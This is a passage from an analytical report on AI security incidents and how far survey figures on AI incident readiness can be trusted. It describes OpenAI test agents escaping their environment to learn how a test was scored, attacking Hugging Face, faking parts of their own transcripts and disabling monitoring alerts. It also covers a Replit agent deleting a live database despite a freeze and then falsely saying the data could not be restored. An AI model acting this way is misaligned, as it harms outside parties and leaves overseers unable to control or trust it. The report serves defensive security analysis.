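OpenAI found misbehaving agents itself, but learned from Hugging Face which incident they had caused. This explains most of the apparent disagreement between the published accounts. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. California's attorney general, whose lawsuit is discussed below, writes that by OpenAI's own account it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. According to the technical report, OpenAI's staff found the agents and discovered Hugging Face credentials among their files. When the staff contacted Hugging Face, it had already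 replaced two of those credentials while responding to a break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, also identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

Hugging Face noticed its intrusion much faster. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts its security data helped to connect several signals into one alert. The intruders had a little under two and a half days inside, from the first leak from a production machine early on Saturday 11 July to the last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered, on the afternoon of Monday 13 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that no signal reached anyone that quickly over that weekend.

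#### Containment and notification

Hugging Face contained the break-in with standard measures. It closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters. It reported the incident to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

OpenAI had to contain its agents twice. The repairs of 5 and 6 July lasted less than two days. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access using material from the earlier intrusion that the first clean-up had missed. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and by 14:43 agents were reading stolen secrets from OpenAI's internal store, 956 in all. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, but not until the early hours of 20 July.

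OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Staff paged for a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A pause on that schedule would have come well before 14:43.

Some of the later steps have no close parallel in an ordinary break-in. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the workloads using the family of research models involved and locked away the models' weights. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that was still running. A company that wants to withdraw a model therefore needs a list of every copy and version, and of every system that uses them.

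OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and told the public a day later. It also had to notify other companies. In an update to its statement, OpenAI said the agents had entered four accounts on four outside services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. An organisation whose agent attacks outsiders may not know at first whom it has to warn.

#### Records

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Schneier quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports that the company recovered about 17,600 attacker actions. It reconstructed them from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine, and matched those against logs from its own platform. Hugging Face obtained the outside logs while stopping the intrusion, so luck partly explains how complete its account is. Hosted AI models refused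 to help analyse the logs because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines.

These records let Hugging Face describe the harm fairly precisely. It concluded that the agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and some operational records of search queries. Eleven days earlier, it could say only that it was still checking. Harm is a separate question from access, and OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 production machines, gained the equivalent of administrator rights on one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

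Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning text, a type of record that conventional investigations lack. These transcripts changed the answer to the first of the five questions. Hugging Face had inferred from the logs that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's July statement gave the same motive. The transcripts indicate that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored.

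However, transcripts are not fully reliable. Agents had looked for ways to falsify their own, and Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% contained falsified steps, all on a small scale. An investigator should therefore check a transcript against logs that the agent cannot write to. There was also so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

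Their independence had limits too. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the research, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the scope and could redact anything not already public, although the investigators report that every important redaction was marked. The scope left out OpenAI's own investigation and its remedies, so the public still depends mostly on the two companies for information about detection, containment and notification.

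### What California alleges

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the incident. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about how securely it tested. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI removed protections from models it knew were dangerous and ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks.

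The state argues that these practices are a public nuisance. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that the attorney general wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

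California still has to prove its allegations, and a complaint is written to win a case. But whether the incident was foreseeable matters for deciding which control failed. OpenAI calls the incident a rare and unexpected combination of events, and the agents did exploit previously unknown software flaws. However, OpenAI's timeline lists three occasions before 8 July when staff saw agents doing things that the environment should have prevented. The specific flaws may have been unforeseeable, but by 5 July it was clear that these agents looked for flaws and sometimes found them. The spokesperson's reply does little to show that the incident was unforeseeable, because a problem that every lab has identified is easier to foresee.

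Some evidence supports the claim that the problem is widespread. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents in which agents left their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

### Wrong advice at Meta

The public account of the Meta case is much less detailed. In March 2026 The Information, a technology news site, described an internal Meta incident report. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague gave it to an AI agent to analyse. The agent posted a wrong answer on the forum without the colleague's approval. When the first employee followed it, a large amount of company and user data became accessible to engineers who had no permission to see it.

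The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta gave it the second-highest rating on its severity scale. Meta confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data. Its spokesperson also stressed that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee knew the answer came from a bot.

Someone was able to open sensitive data to a large group of colleagues because of a forum post, and no second person or automatic check stopped the change. Press coverage of a "rogue agent" and Meta's emphasis on the employee both leave out this missing control. The same thing could have happened if an engineer had posted the wrong answer. The agent's own failure was to post without permission. If a person had to approve each post, the colleague who had asked the agent to work out the answer might have caught the mistake, but only by checking that answer themselves.

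Two hours is a short exposure for a data incident. The coverage gives few details about how Meta noticed it or what records the company used, so Meta's statement that nobody mishandled the data is hard for outsiders to assess.

### McHire

McHire is the website through which people apply for jobs at McDonald's restaurants. Applicants talk to a chatbot called Olivia, which the software company Paradox.ai built. In June 2025, two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, began investigating after reading complaints about the chatbot's odd answers. According to *Wired*, they first looked for prompt injection flaws and found none.

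They then used the login page for Paradox.ai's staff to get into a test account, with "123456" as both username and password. From there, by changing the application number in a request, they could see another applicant's record, including contact details and chat history. The furniture retailer's website had the same flaw with order numbers.

Nobody at Paradox.ai had noticed. The company later said that the test account had not been used since 2019 and that it should have shut the account down. The researchers reported the problem to both companies on the evening of 30 June, the password stopped working within two hours, and Paradox.ai confirmed a full fix the next day. The response was fast, but by then the password had been guessable for years.

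The researchers, Carroll and Curry, wrote of 64 million applications. They took that figure from the record numbers, and it measures how many records were within reach. Paradox.ai emphasised that the researchers had viewed the details of only five applicants and that no other outsider had used the account. Both descriptions can be true, but Paradox.ai's depends on access logs that it holds and the researchers could not check.

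The model had no part in the McHire failure, although the incident involved an AI system's data and appears in many lists of AI incidents. The same website would have leaked data collected on paper forms in the same way.

### A deleted production database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, spent several days building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes code and runs commands. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent more than once that nothing should change. The agent still ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

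Lemkin noticed the loss himself when he returned to the project. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote publicly that the deletion should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases, where an agent may experiment, from production databases, which hold live data. He also promised a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but not change anything.

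The freeze existed only as text that the model read. The agent's account had permission to delete the live data, so nothing outside the model enforced the freeze. The equivalent for the retailer would be writing the £100 refund limit in the system instructions but leaving it out of the refund tool.

Lemkin reconstructed events largely from his chat with the agent, and posted screenshots of it. The chat is useful for showing which commands ran, but the agent's account of why it ran them needs more caution. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent produced text about having panicked, and many news stories repeated it as the cause. A model generates such an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be restored. The database's log would be much better evidence of what happened.

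### Grading the failures

The table grades the controls whose failure mattered most in each case. The Hugging Face break-in has separate rows for the two companies because it was an AI incident for OpenAI, while for Hugging Face it was an attack carried out with AI, mostly against conventional infrastructure.

| Incident | Control that failed | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, at OpenAI | Isolation of the test environment | Extended |
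| Hugging Face break-in, at OpenAI | Rules for when to stop a flagged agent | Extended |
| Hugging Face break-in, at Hugging Face | Safe processing of outsiders' files; protection of credentials | Carried over |
| Meta | Review of changes to data access | Carried over |
| Meta | Approval before the agent posts | Extended |
| McHire | Passwords, removal of old accounts, permission checks | Carried over |
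| Replit | Separation of development and production | Carried over |

The "extended" grade for OpenAI's isolation can be challenged from both sides. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, an analysis on the blog of the company Uphack, the security engineer Horatau (2026) argues that engineers have dealt with escapes from isolated environments for over 30 years, and that a modern design assumes the isolation will eventually break. In his view, OpenAI ran hostile code in an environment that nobody had built for it, so he would probably grade the control as carried over. His diagnosis is persuasive, but "extended" still fits because the environment also served ordinary research work, for which its settings may have been adequate, and OpenAI's repairs consisted largely of stricter settings: less outbound access, stronger separation between runs, and no shared service for installing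 software.

The opposite challenge is that OpenAI lacked a distinct control, a monitor that reads the models' reasoning and flags signs of cheating or escape. OpenAI had such monitors for some internal uses but had concentrated them on coding work. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discuss the plan openly in the transcripts, and it is a good reason to build the monitor. But OpenAI was estimating the performance of its own product with hindsight. Boone also reports OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

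OpenAI didn't need to read the agents' reasoning to know that something was wrong, because its conventional tools had already raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. Elastic, which sells detection software, says its existing rules already watch for the types of behaviour that Hugging Face recorded at the other end of the attack. Elastic profits from this conclusion, but OpenAI's alerts support it. OpenAI lacked a rule for acting on those alerts. It has now begun to extend its existing incident response plan with such a rule, which defines levels of severity and names people who may stop a test.

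The Replit grade is also doubtful because it depends on which control is considered to have failed. If it was the code freeze, the control needed extending, because a freeze that human developers would respect has to become a technical barrier when an agent does the work. But separating development from production would have protected the data with or without a freeze, and that is a long-established practice that needs no special settings for AI. The agent should not have had the password to the live database. Agents do make a lack of separation more dangerous, since a careful human developer can have excessive access for years and never misuse it.

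The grade for the Meta case depends on which failure is treated as decisive. The table lists the review of access changes first because it would have stopped the exposure regardless of who gave the advice. A reader who puts the agent's unapproved post first would grade the case as "extended", but neither reading supports a grade of "distinct".

### Which incidents become public

No distinct control appears in that table, but this doesn't show that organisations rarely need one, because the four cases were chosen for being well known and different from each other. Other cases would give a different table. Including EchoLeak would add a distinct control, because Microsoft's prompt injection classifier was among the defences that missed it. The thefts that began at suppliers such as Salesloft Drift and LiteLLM would add failures of vendor access.

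Even four incidents drawn at random would be weak evidence of how often a distinct control is the main failure. If it were the main failure in a quarter of all AI incidents, the chance that none of the four was of that type would be 0.75^4, or about 32%. If the true share were half, the chance would still be about 6%. Calculating an incident rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of AI agents in use or the hours they ran, and nobody publishes one that covers all organisations.

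Published incidents are a biased sample. An incident becomes public when somebody notices it, has the records to explain it, and either wants to publish or has to. Each condition filters out some types of failure more than others.

Incident reports probably omit the failures that matter most for the argument about distinct controls, because those failures are hard to detect. A deleted database is obvious to its owner, but when a customer's message manipulates an agent into paying a refund, the record looks like any other refund, and the retailer may never learn that there was an incident to report. Outside researchers add to the imbalance because they can try a weak password or change a record number remotely, but cannot inspect a company's agent memory or training data. A large share of conventional flaws among published cases may therefore partly reflect how easy those flaws are to find.

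Companies' incentives affect which of the remaining incidents become public. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, a serious incident by most standards. It told the maker of the affected software the next day, but the public learned of the incident only after the agents had attacked another company. California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it would not give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is right, the public has seen detailed accounts of only a small fraction of the cases at a single company, probably the most dramatic ones.

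Investigators feel the pressure too. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they risked discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR now wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and give the most serious ones to independent investigators. A complete log at even one company would be enough to calculate that company's incident rate.

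Some biases exaggerate the model's role. News outlets prefer stories about agents that disobey, so a leak at a company without AI gets less attention than the same leak involving a chatbot. AI companies also have a reason to describe an incident as evidence of what their models can do, which makes an ordinary security failure sound like a scientific result. The difficulty of detection hides the model's role, and there is no good way to tell from published cases which effect is larger.

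A single well-documented incident can still show that a particular failure is possible. The McHire incident shows that an AI product can expose millions of records through a flaw that any web tester knows how to find. OpenAI's July incident shows that a company with expert staff and working alarms can see its agents break out and let them continue. A security team can check for both problems without knowing how common they are, by trying old passwords on its own systems and asking who has the authority to stop an agent on a weekend.

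## Judging survey figures on AI security readiness

Survey results on AI incidents differ widely, although hundreds of organisations answer the same question in each survey, which seems to offer an incident rate that published cases cannot. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing AI agents, announced that 88% of firms had experienced or suspected an AI agent incident in the previous twelve months. IBM (2026) announced that just over 20% of organisations had reported a breach targeting their AI models or applications.

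Both figures can be accurate, because the two companies asked different people different questions. Before using either in a budget request, a reader should find out who answered, who paid for the survey, what counted as an incident and what the percentage is a percentage of. It also helps to know how the same organisations do on ordinary security. If most of them have no plan for an AI incident, the gap is specific to AI only if they have plans for other kinds of incident.

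### 88% and one in five

Gravitee's respondents were 750 senior technology staff, 500 in the US and 250 in the UK, at organisations with more than 250 employees. IT Brief UK's *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight* (2026) lists their job titles, which include chief information officer and head of platform. They probably know which agents their company runs, but they may not know which alerts turned out to be real. According to CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026), the polling firm Opinion Matters asked in December 2025 whether the organisation had "experienced or suspected an AI agent-related security or data privacy incident". A yes therefore covers both confirmed leaks and unconfirmed suspicions. Gravitee's examples of incidents also include agents that acted on outdated information, which may mean only that an agent gave a wrong answer.

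IBM's figure comes from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm that interviewed people at 602 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The previous edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), defines a breach as an event that potentially puts confidential records at risk. This year's study covers only breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). The database that Replit's agent deleted, with around 2,400 records, would have been too small to qualify, and the McHire exposure far too large.

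IBM's "one in five organisations" means one in five organisations that had a mid-sized data breach. To turn this into a share of all organisations, a reader would need to know what share have such a breach in a year. If one in ten does, for example, about 2% of all organisations had an AI-related breach.

The 88% looks high beside the results of a UK government survey. *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that 69% of large businesses had identified a cyber breach or attack of any kind, including phishing, in the past year. Only 155 large businesses took part, so the 69% could easily be seven points too high or too low, and the survey covered UK businesses, while two-thirds of Gravitee's respondents were American. Even so, AI agent incidents are unlikely to be more common than all breaches and attacks put together,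 so the 88% probably includes many events that a security team would not record as incidents.

Gravitee's other headline claim, that large firms run 3 million agents, is an extrapolation. Respondents reported an average of 36.9 agents, which Gravitee multiplied by 85,250, the official count of US and UK businesses with at least 250 employees. A few respondents with thousands of agents can greatly raise the average, and the calculation assumes that firms outside the survey resemble those in it. The share of agents that nobody monitors is also uncertain. It is 47% in Gravitee's press release and 53% in CSO Online. The two figures add up to 100%, so one source probably swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares.

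By June, Mitchell (2026) was reporting a new Gravitee total of 7.2 million agents in *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns*. The number of agents may have more than doubled in six months. But the February figure came from respondents with a broader mix of job titles than the June one, and a different mix of respondents can shift an average as much as a real change in what the survey measures.

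Figures also lose their qualifications as people repeat them. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* cites Gravitee's 88% as the share that "reported AI agent security incidents", omitting the word "suspected". It gives the sample as 919 people.

### Counting the unsure

Check Point, which sells network and cloud security, published a survey of 1,042 security and IT professionals that the research firm Cybersecurity Insiders ran in early 2026. TechInformed (2026) reports that 54% had confirmed at least one AI-related security incident, and that another 24% suspected one but lacked the records to confirm it. Check Point's *AI adoption creates critical cloud security gaps for enterprises* instead describes the second group as organisations that "cannot confirm due to lack of visibility", which doesn't necessarily mean they suspect an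 incident. asmag (2026) adds the two groups together and reports that 78% had "confirmed or suspected" incidents.

The definition of an incident is also very broad. The most common type, at 41%, was staff using AI tools without approval. This may break company policy, but it involves no attack on an AI system and doesn't necessarily leak data. Attacks that used AI-generated content, such as phishing emails and deepfakes, were second at 37%. The Arup fraud would count here, although the thieves didn't attack an AI system. Leaks of sensitive data to or through AI services were third at 32%. Some of these are AI incidents in the strict sense, but the category would also include an employee pasting a customer list into a chatbot.

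The 32% who reported a leak amount to about 333 respondents if the percentage is of everyone surveyed, but about 180 if it is only of those with a confirmed incident.

Check Point has an interest in the result. Its full report, *Securing the AI Transformation* (2026), says in the introduction that it will close with a plan for moving to a "hybrid mesh" security architecture, which is also Check Point's name for what it sells. This doesn't make the answers false, and some of the survey's narrower questions are more useful than the headline. For example, 45% of respondents said their organisation had a documented AI security policy, but only 14% said it actively enforced and audited one. People can disagree about what an incident is, but they can fairly easily find out whether a policy exists and has been audited.

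Survey results can differ widely even when the same organisation does the research, as two Cloud Security Alliance surveys show. The Alliance published both in April 2026, and IT and security professionals answered both online.

- Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports that 65% of 418 respondents had AI agent-related incidents in the past year. Token Security, which sells identity security for agents, paid for the survey.
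- Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 47% of 445 respondents had a security incident involving an agent. Zenity, which sells agent security and governance, paid for this one.

Each survey's sponsor helped write the questionnaire. With random samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about seven points, and the difference here is eighteen. The rest must come from the wording, who chose to answer, or timing. "AI agent-related incident" is a looser phrase than "security incident involving an AI agent". Timing may also explain part of the difference, because agent use was growing quickly and the Zenity survey ran in the autumn of 2025, before the Token survey in January 2026.

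The Zenity survey is another case in which uncertain answers were treated as a yes. In the survey, 53% of organisations said agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 8% said agents never did. The remaining 39% presumably did not know or gave an answer in between. Zenity's chief executive described such violations as routine for nine in ten organisations, which is true only if every organisation that did not answer "never" has them routinely.

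Adding up a survey's percentages can reveal a wrong denominator. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* describes a survey in which 65% of enterprises had seen an agent act outside its scope. It reports that "of those", 29% suffered measurable harm and 36% caught a near miss. But 29 and 36 add up to 65, so these are probably shares of all the enterprises surveyed. If so, 29% of all the enterprises suffered harm, rather than the 19% that "of those" implies.

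Another approach is to measure organisations' systems instead of asking people. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) presents data that the vendor Orca Security collected from the cloud systems of more than 1,200 organisations. These data don't depend on what people remember or what they call an incident. However, they cover only organisations on Orca's platform, and they can show whether a setting is on but not whether staff would know what to do in an emergency.

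### How the same organisations do on ordinary security

Most of these surveys recruit people who work in security or technology, often at large companies, and who choose to take part. For the UK government survey, by contrast, the research company Ipsos drew a random sample of 2,112 businesses, interviewed them mostly by telephone, and weighted the answers to match all UK businesses. DSIT's technical report gives a margin of error of 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points for results covering all businesses. The survey still relies on what organisations say about themselves, and they can only report breaches they have noticed.

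Between August and December 2025, 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and 24% of these had practices or processes for managing its security risks. That 24% is less alarming when compared with the figures for ordinary security. Of all businesses, only 25% had a formal incident response plan, 15% reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, and 47% required two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login.

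Only about 7% of UK businesses (24% of 31%) have security practices for AI, but most of the other 93% had no AI plans. A seller could quote the 7% alone to make readiness look much worse. Even the 24% slightly understates readiness, because its base includes businesses that are still considering AI and may have nothing to secure yet.

The baseline also depends heavily on size. About 81% of UK businesses with employees have fewer than ten, so "all businesses" mostly means very small firms. Among large businesses, 76% had a formal incident response plan and 48% reviewed their immediate suppliers. A bank or a national retailer should compare itself with these large-business figures.

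Cyber Daily's *Majority of CISOs not ready for the next big cyber attack* (2026) reports that Sygnia, a firm that sells incident response, surveyed more than 600 security decision-makers. Nearly all of their organisations (99%) had an incident response plan, but 73% of the senior security leaders said they would not be completely ready if an attack came tomorrow. Three-quarters said communications and legal questions slowed their decisions.

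The 99% is far above the UK's 76% for large businesses, probably because Sygnia surveyed organisations that already employ senior security staff. The 73% depends on the word "completely", since a careful security chief might never claim to be completely ready for anything, and Sygnia benefits from a high number. But the delays that respondents described are specific and believable, and they would slow the response to an AI incident as much as to any other.

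IBM's study allows a closer comparison because the same organisations answered questions about both AI and ordinary security. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 40% used access controls on their AI models and data. It also reports that 37% encrypted sensitive data both in storage and in transit. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), 53% did not and 10% were unsure. Encryption is decades old and regulators have long asked for it, yet these organisations had adopted it no more widely than access controls for AI.

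This suggests that much of the gap in AI security is part of a general gap in security, but how much depends on whether the same organisations lack both kinds of control. Of every 100 organisations in the study, 40 controlled access to AI and 37 encrypted their data, but these totals don't show how far the two groups overlap. If they are mostly the same organisations, the rest are weak at security in general, including AI. If they are mostly different, many otherwise careful firms have overlooked AI. A survey could measure the overlap by reporting how many organisations with a given ordinary control lack its AI equivalent.

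By contrast, 52% of the 3,934 business and technology leaders PwC surveyed in 71 countries named "adversarial AI attacks" as their biggest gap in preparedness, according to *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds* (Muncaster, 2026). This is the best survey evidence that AI poses a problem of its own, because leaders ranked it above other threats. Prompt injection alone gives them a good technical reason to worry.

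However, the answer measures how leaders feel, and new threats tend to feel worse than familiar ones. A ranking also shows which gap seems largest, but not how large it is. Muncaster takes "adversarial AI attacks" in the technical sense of attacks on AI systems, but some of the business leaders may have thought of adversaries who use AI. In the same survey, only 49% had fully implemented data classification and 48% data loss prevention. Without these, a company struggles to determine which documents an AI assistant should be allowed to search.

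The two results are compatible. Most of what small businesses lack in AI incident readiness is probably due to their general lack of incident planning, since a firm with no incident response plan has nothing to extend to AI. Most large companies have a plan, so their gaps in AI readiness are more likely to be specific to AI.

| Survey | Who answered | Sponsor or publisher | Result | Percentage of what |
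|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | 750 technology leaders, US and UK | Gravitee, sells agent management | 88% had or suspected an AI agent incident | Respondents at firms with over 250 staff |
| TechInformed on Check Point | 1,042 security and IT professionals | Check Point, sells network security | 54% confirmed an AI-related incident | All respondents |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | Token Security, sells agent identity security | 65% had an AI agent-related incident | All respondents |
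| Cloud Security Alliance, autumn 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | Zenity, sells agent security | 47% had a security incident involving an agent | All respondents |
| IBM | People at 602 organisations | IBM, sells security products and services | Just over 20% had an AI-related breach | Organisations with a mid-sized data breach |
| DSIT | 2,112 UK businesses, random sample | UK government | 24% have practices for AI risks | Businesses using, adopting or considering AI |
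| Cyber Daily on Sygnia | Over 600 security decision-makers | Sygnia, sells incident response | 73% not completely ready for an attack | Senior security leaders |
| Muncaster on PwC | 3,934 business and technology leaders | PwC, sells consulting | 52% name AI attacks as the biggest gap | All respondents |

### Working through IBM's 92%

The most quoted number from IBM's 2026 study is that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. This means little on its own, because organisations without such a breach might lack those controls just as often. The 92% can be compared with the 40% figure for the whole sample.

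Of the 602 organisations surveyed, about 120 had an AI-related breach, and about 110 of those (92%) did not use access controls on AI. In the whole sample, about 361 organisations (60%) did not use them, which leaves about 251 without these controls among the other 482.

| | AI-related breach | Other breach | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 120 | 482 | 602 |
| Lacked access controls on AI | 110 | 251 | 361 |
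| Share | 92% | 52% | 60% |

Using the more exact 21% instead of one in five barely changes the result. Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked the controls, compared with 52% of those without one. One would expect this difference if access controls prevent such breaches.

The calculation is valid only if both questions measure the same thing, and they may not. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a critical reading of the full study, explains that "proper" controls include role-based access, which ties permissions to a person's job, and multifactor authentication. The 40% is the share of organisations that applied any access controls to AI models and data. An organisation whose chatbot needs only a password might lack "proper" controls and still belong to the 40%.

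The wording of the question could account for the whole difference. Suppose 38 of the 110 organisations, about a third, answered as they did because they had some access control but not a proper one. Then 72 of the 120 had none, which is 60%, the same as in the whole sample. The real difference is probably between zero and forty points.

Even a real difference would not prove that missing controls caused the breaches. Organisations that fail to control access to their AI systems probably neglect other security measures too, and any of those gaps could have let the attacker in. Hindsight may also affect the answers. After an AI-related breach, investigators examine who could reach the model and often find something wrong, while a company that lost data through a stolen laptop may never have checked its AI access controls.

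A third problem is that the study includes only organisations that had a breach. If an organisation's access controls stopped an attack and it had no breach that year, the study omits it, along with the evidence that the controls worked. Some of the other 482 organisations may also use little AI and have few models to protect. Counting them as lacking controls would make the 52% too high as a measure of neglect and hide part of any real difference.

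In the 2025 edition, 13% of 600 organisations had an AI-related breach, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls. About two of the 78 breached organisations had proper controls in 2025, compared with about ten of 126 in 2026. Ponemon recruits different organisations each year, so the change does not show that any organisation improved. IBM warns in its 2025 methodology that margins of error do not apply, because the sample was not random and probably favoured organisations with mature security programmes.

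IBM sells identity and data security products, so it benefits if readers conclude that they need more access control. Adding access control is still sound advice, but EchoLeak and the Replit deletion are better evidence for it than the 92% figure.

### What caused the AI-related breaches

IBM's findings on causes are probably the strongest survey evidence for extending existing controls. The two most common types of AI-related incident were compromised APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another), applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads (27%). Application security teams have protected both APIs and cloud settings for years. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) concludes that these are the same hygiene problems as before, around a new and valuable asset. IBM also found similar incident rates for open-source models and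 those from outside vendors, which suggests that the choice of model matters less than the systems around it.

Secondary sources also report these percentages differently. Joos (2026) reports in *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* that about one in five AI-related breaches began with an API, a connected application or a cloud setting. IBM's own figures imply at least 27%, and up to 54% if no incident involved both types. By any of these figures, a large share of AI-related breaches had some other cause.

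The 2025 edition gives more detail on the others. Respondents could choose several types, and 24% chose model inversion (reconstructing private training data from a model's answers), 21% model evasion (crafting inputs to fool a model), 17% prompt injection and 15% data poisoning. These attacks target the model itself, and at least some need distinct controls. The survey may also undercount them, since a poisoned model is harder to notice than a compromised API.

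The definition of an AI-related breach also biases the results towards conventional causes. Baker Donelson describes such a breach as a compromise of AI systems, training data or infrastructure. If an attacker enters a badly configured cloud server that hosts a model, the breach counts as AI-related even though the model played no part. A study that includes such breaches will find that many of them began with cloud misconfiguration.

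Model inversion and prompt injection were the most expensive incident types in 2026, with average losses of $6.07 million and $5.89 million. Breaches through connected applications, APIs and plug-ins averaged $4.37 million. Sellers of AI-specific products could fairly cite these figures as a sign that the rarer attacks may do more damage, but the ranking could easily change next year. Each average rests on a few dozen organisations at most, and Ponemon extrapolates costs from interviews instead of taking them from company accounts.

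The categories also overlap in practice. If an attacker takes over a plug-in and uses it to feed hidden instructions to the retailer's agent, one respondent might report a compromised plug-in and another a prompt injection.

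## Deciding between one security programme and two

Handling an injection that arrives through a compromised plug-in takes people who know how plug-ins log in and people who know how a model reacts to hostile text. The retailer has to decide how to organise these people, because the grades of the controls don't determine who should run them. It can extend its application security team's remit to cover AI, set up a separate AI security team, or place a few AI specialists inside the existing programme.

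### Extending the existing team's remit

An established security team can delay a release, has someone on call at night, and knows which databases hold customer records. These capabilities take years to build. The team also runs many of the controls that would have limited the damage in published incidents, such as the separation of development from production that Replit lacked. If the same team handles AI security, developers who add a model to a product still go through only one review.

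The main drawback is the time required. Attacking an agent hundreds of times with an adaptive tool takes longer than running a scanner, and staff have to learn how to do it while keeping up with their other work.

A single programme fails when management adds AI to the security team's duties and changes nothing else. The training company SANS's annual survey, sponsored by the application security vendor Backslash, shows signs of this. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 76% of security teams now have a role in governing their organisation's AI, up from 68% a year earlier, while the share of organisations with a formal AI risk programme went from 35% to 36%.

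Bromiley puts more emphasis on another gap, between the 50% of security leaders who reported a formal programme and the 36% of practitioners who did. But only 57 leaders answered, and with groups of these sizes, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 14 points. The result is therefore weak evidence that leaders see programmes their staff don't.

A manager can look for signs that a team is overstretched. Its threat models list the fields on a web form but not the documents an agent reads. Its test reports show only one attempt at each attack. Some agents in production appear in no inventory and so have no owner. WitnessAI's *2026 Enterprise AI Risk Survey* (2026) found that among organisations using or piloting agents, only 18% said security had inventoried and approved every agent. WitnessAI sells AI security software, and a single unlisted agent is enough to fail this test, but security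 teams do need to find unlisted agents.

### Setting up a separate team

A team whose only job is AI security keeps working on it during a patching emergency. Its members can also practise skills that an application security engineer would rarely use, such as searching a trained model for hidden triggers. These advantages matter most to a company that trains its own models or puts agents into dozens of products.

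A company can roughly estimate whether it has enough review work for a separate AI security team. Suppose a thorough review of an AI system takes ten working days, and each system needs four a year because its model, instructions or tools keep changing. Three systems then need 120 days of review a year, a little over half of one person's working year. Thirty systems need 1,200 days, or between five and six people. The length and frequency of reviews are guesses that a company should replace with its own figures, but a firm with three systems will struggle to keep a separate team busy on reviews.

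A separate team also needs its own manager, review process and on-call rota, and it has to agree a boundary with the old team. A single attack can cross that boundary. EchoLeak got past a prompt-injection classifier, which an AI team would probably own, and a link filter and content policy, which web security staff would probably own. Each team could have reviewed its own defences and accepted the remaining risk because it assumed the other team's defences would hold.

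OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026, when one team noticed its agents' messages weeks before the leaders responsible for incident response understood them. Such delays are more likely when a company puts knowledge of AI behaviour in one department and the power to respond in another, though this case doesn't prove that OpenAI's structure caused the delay.

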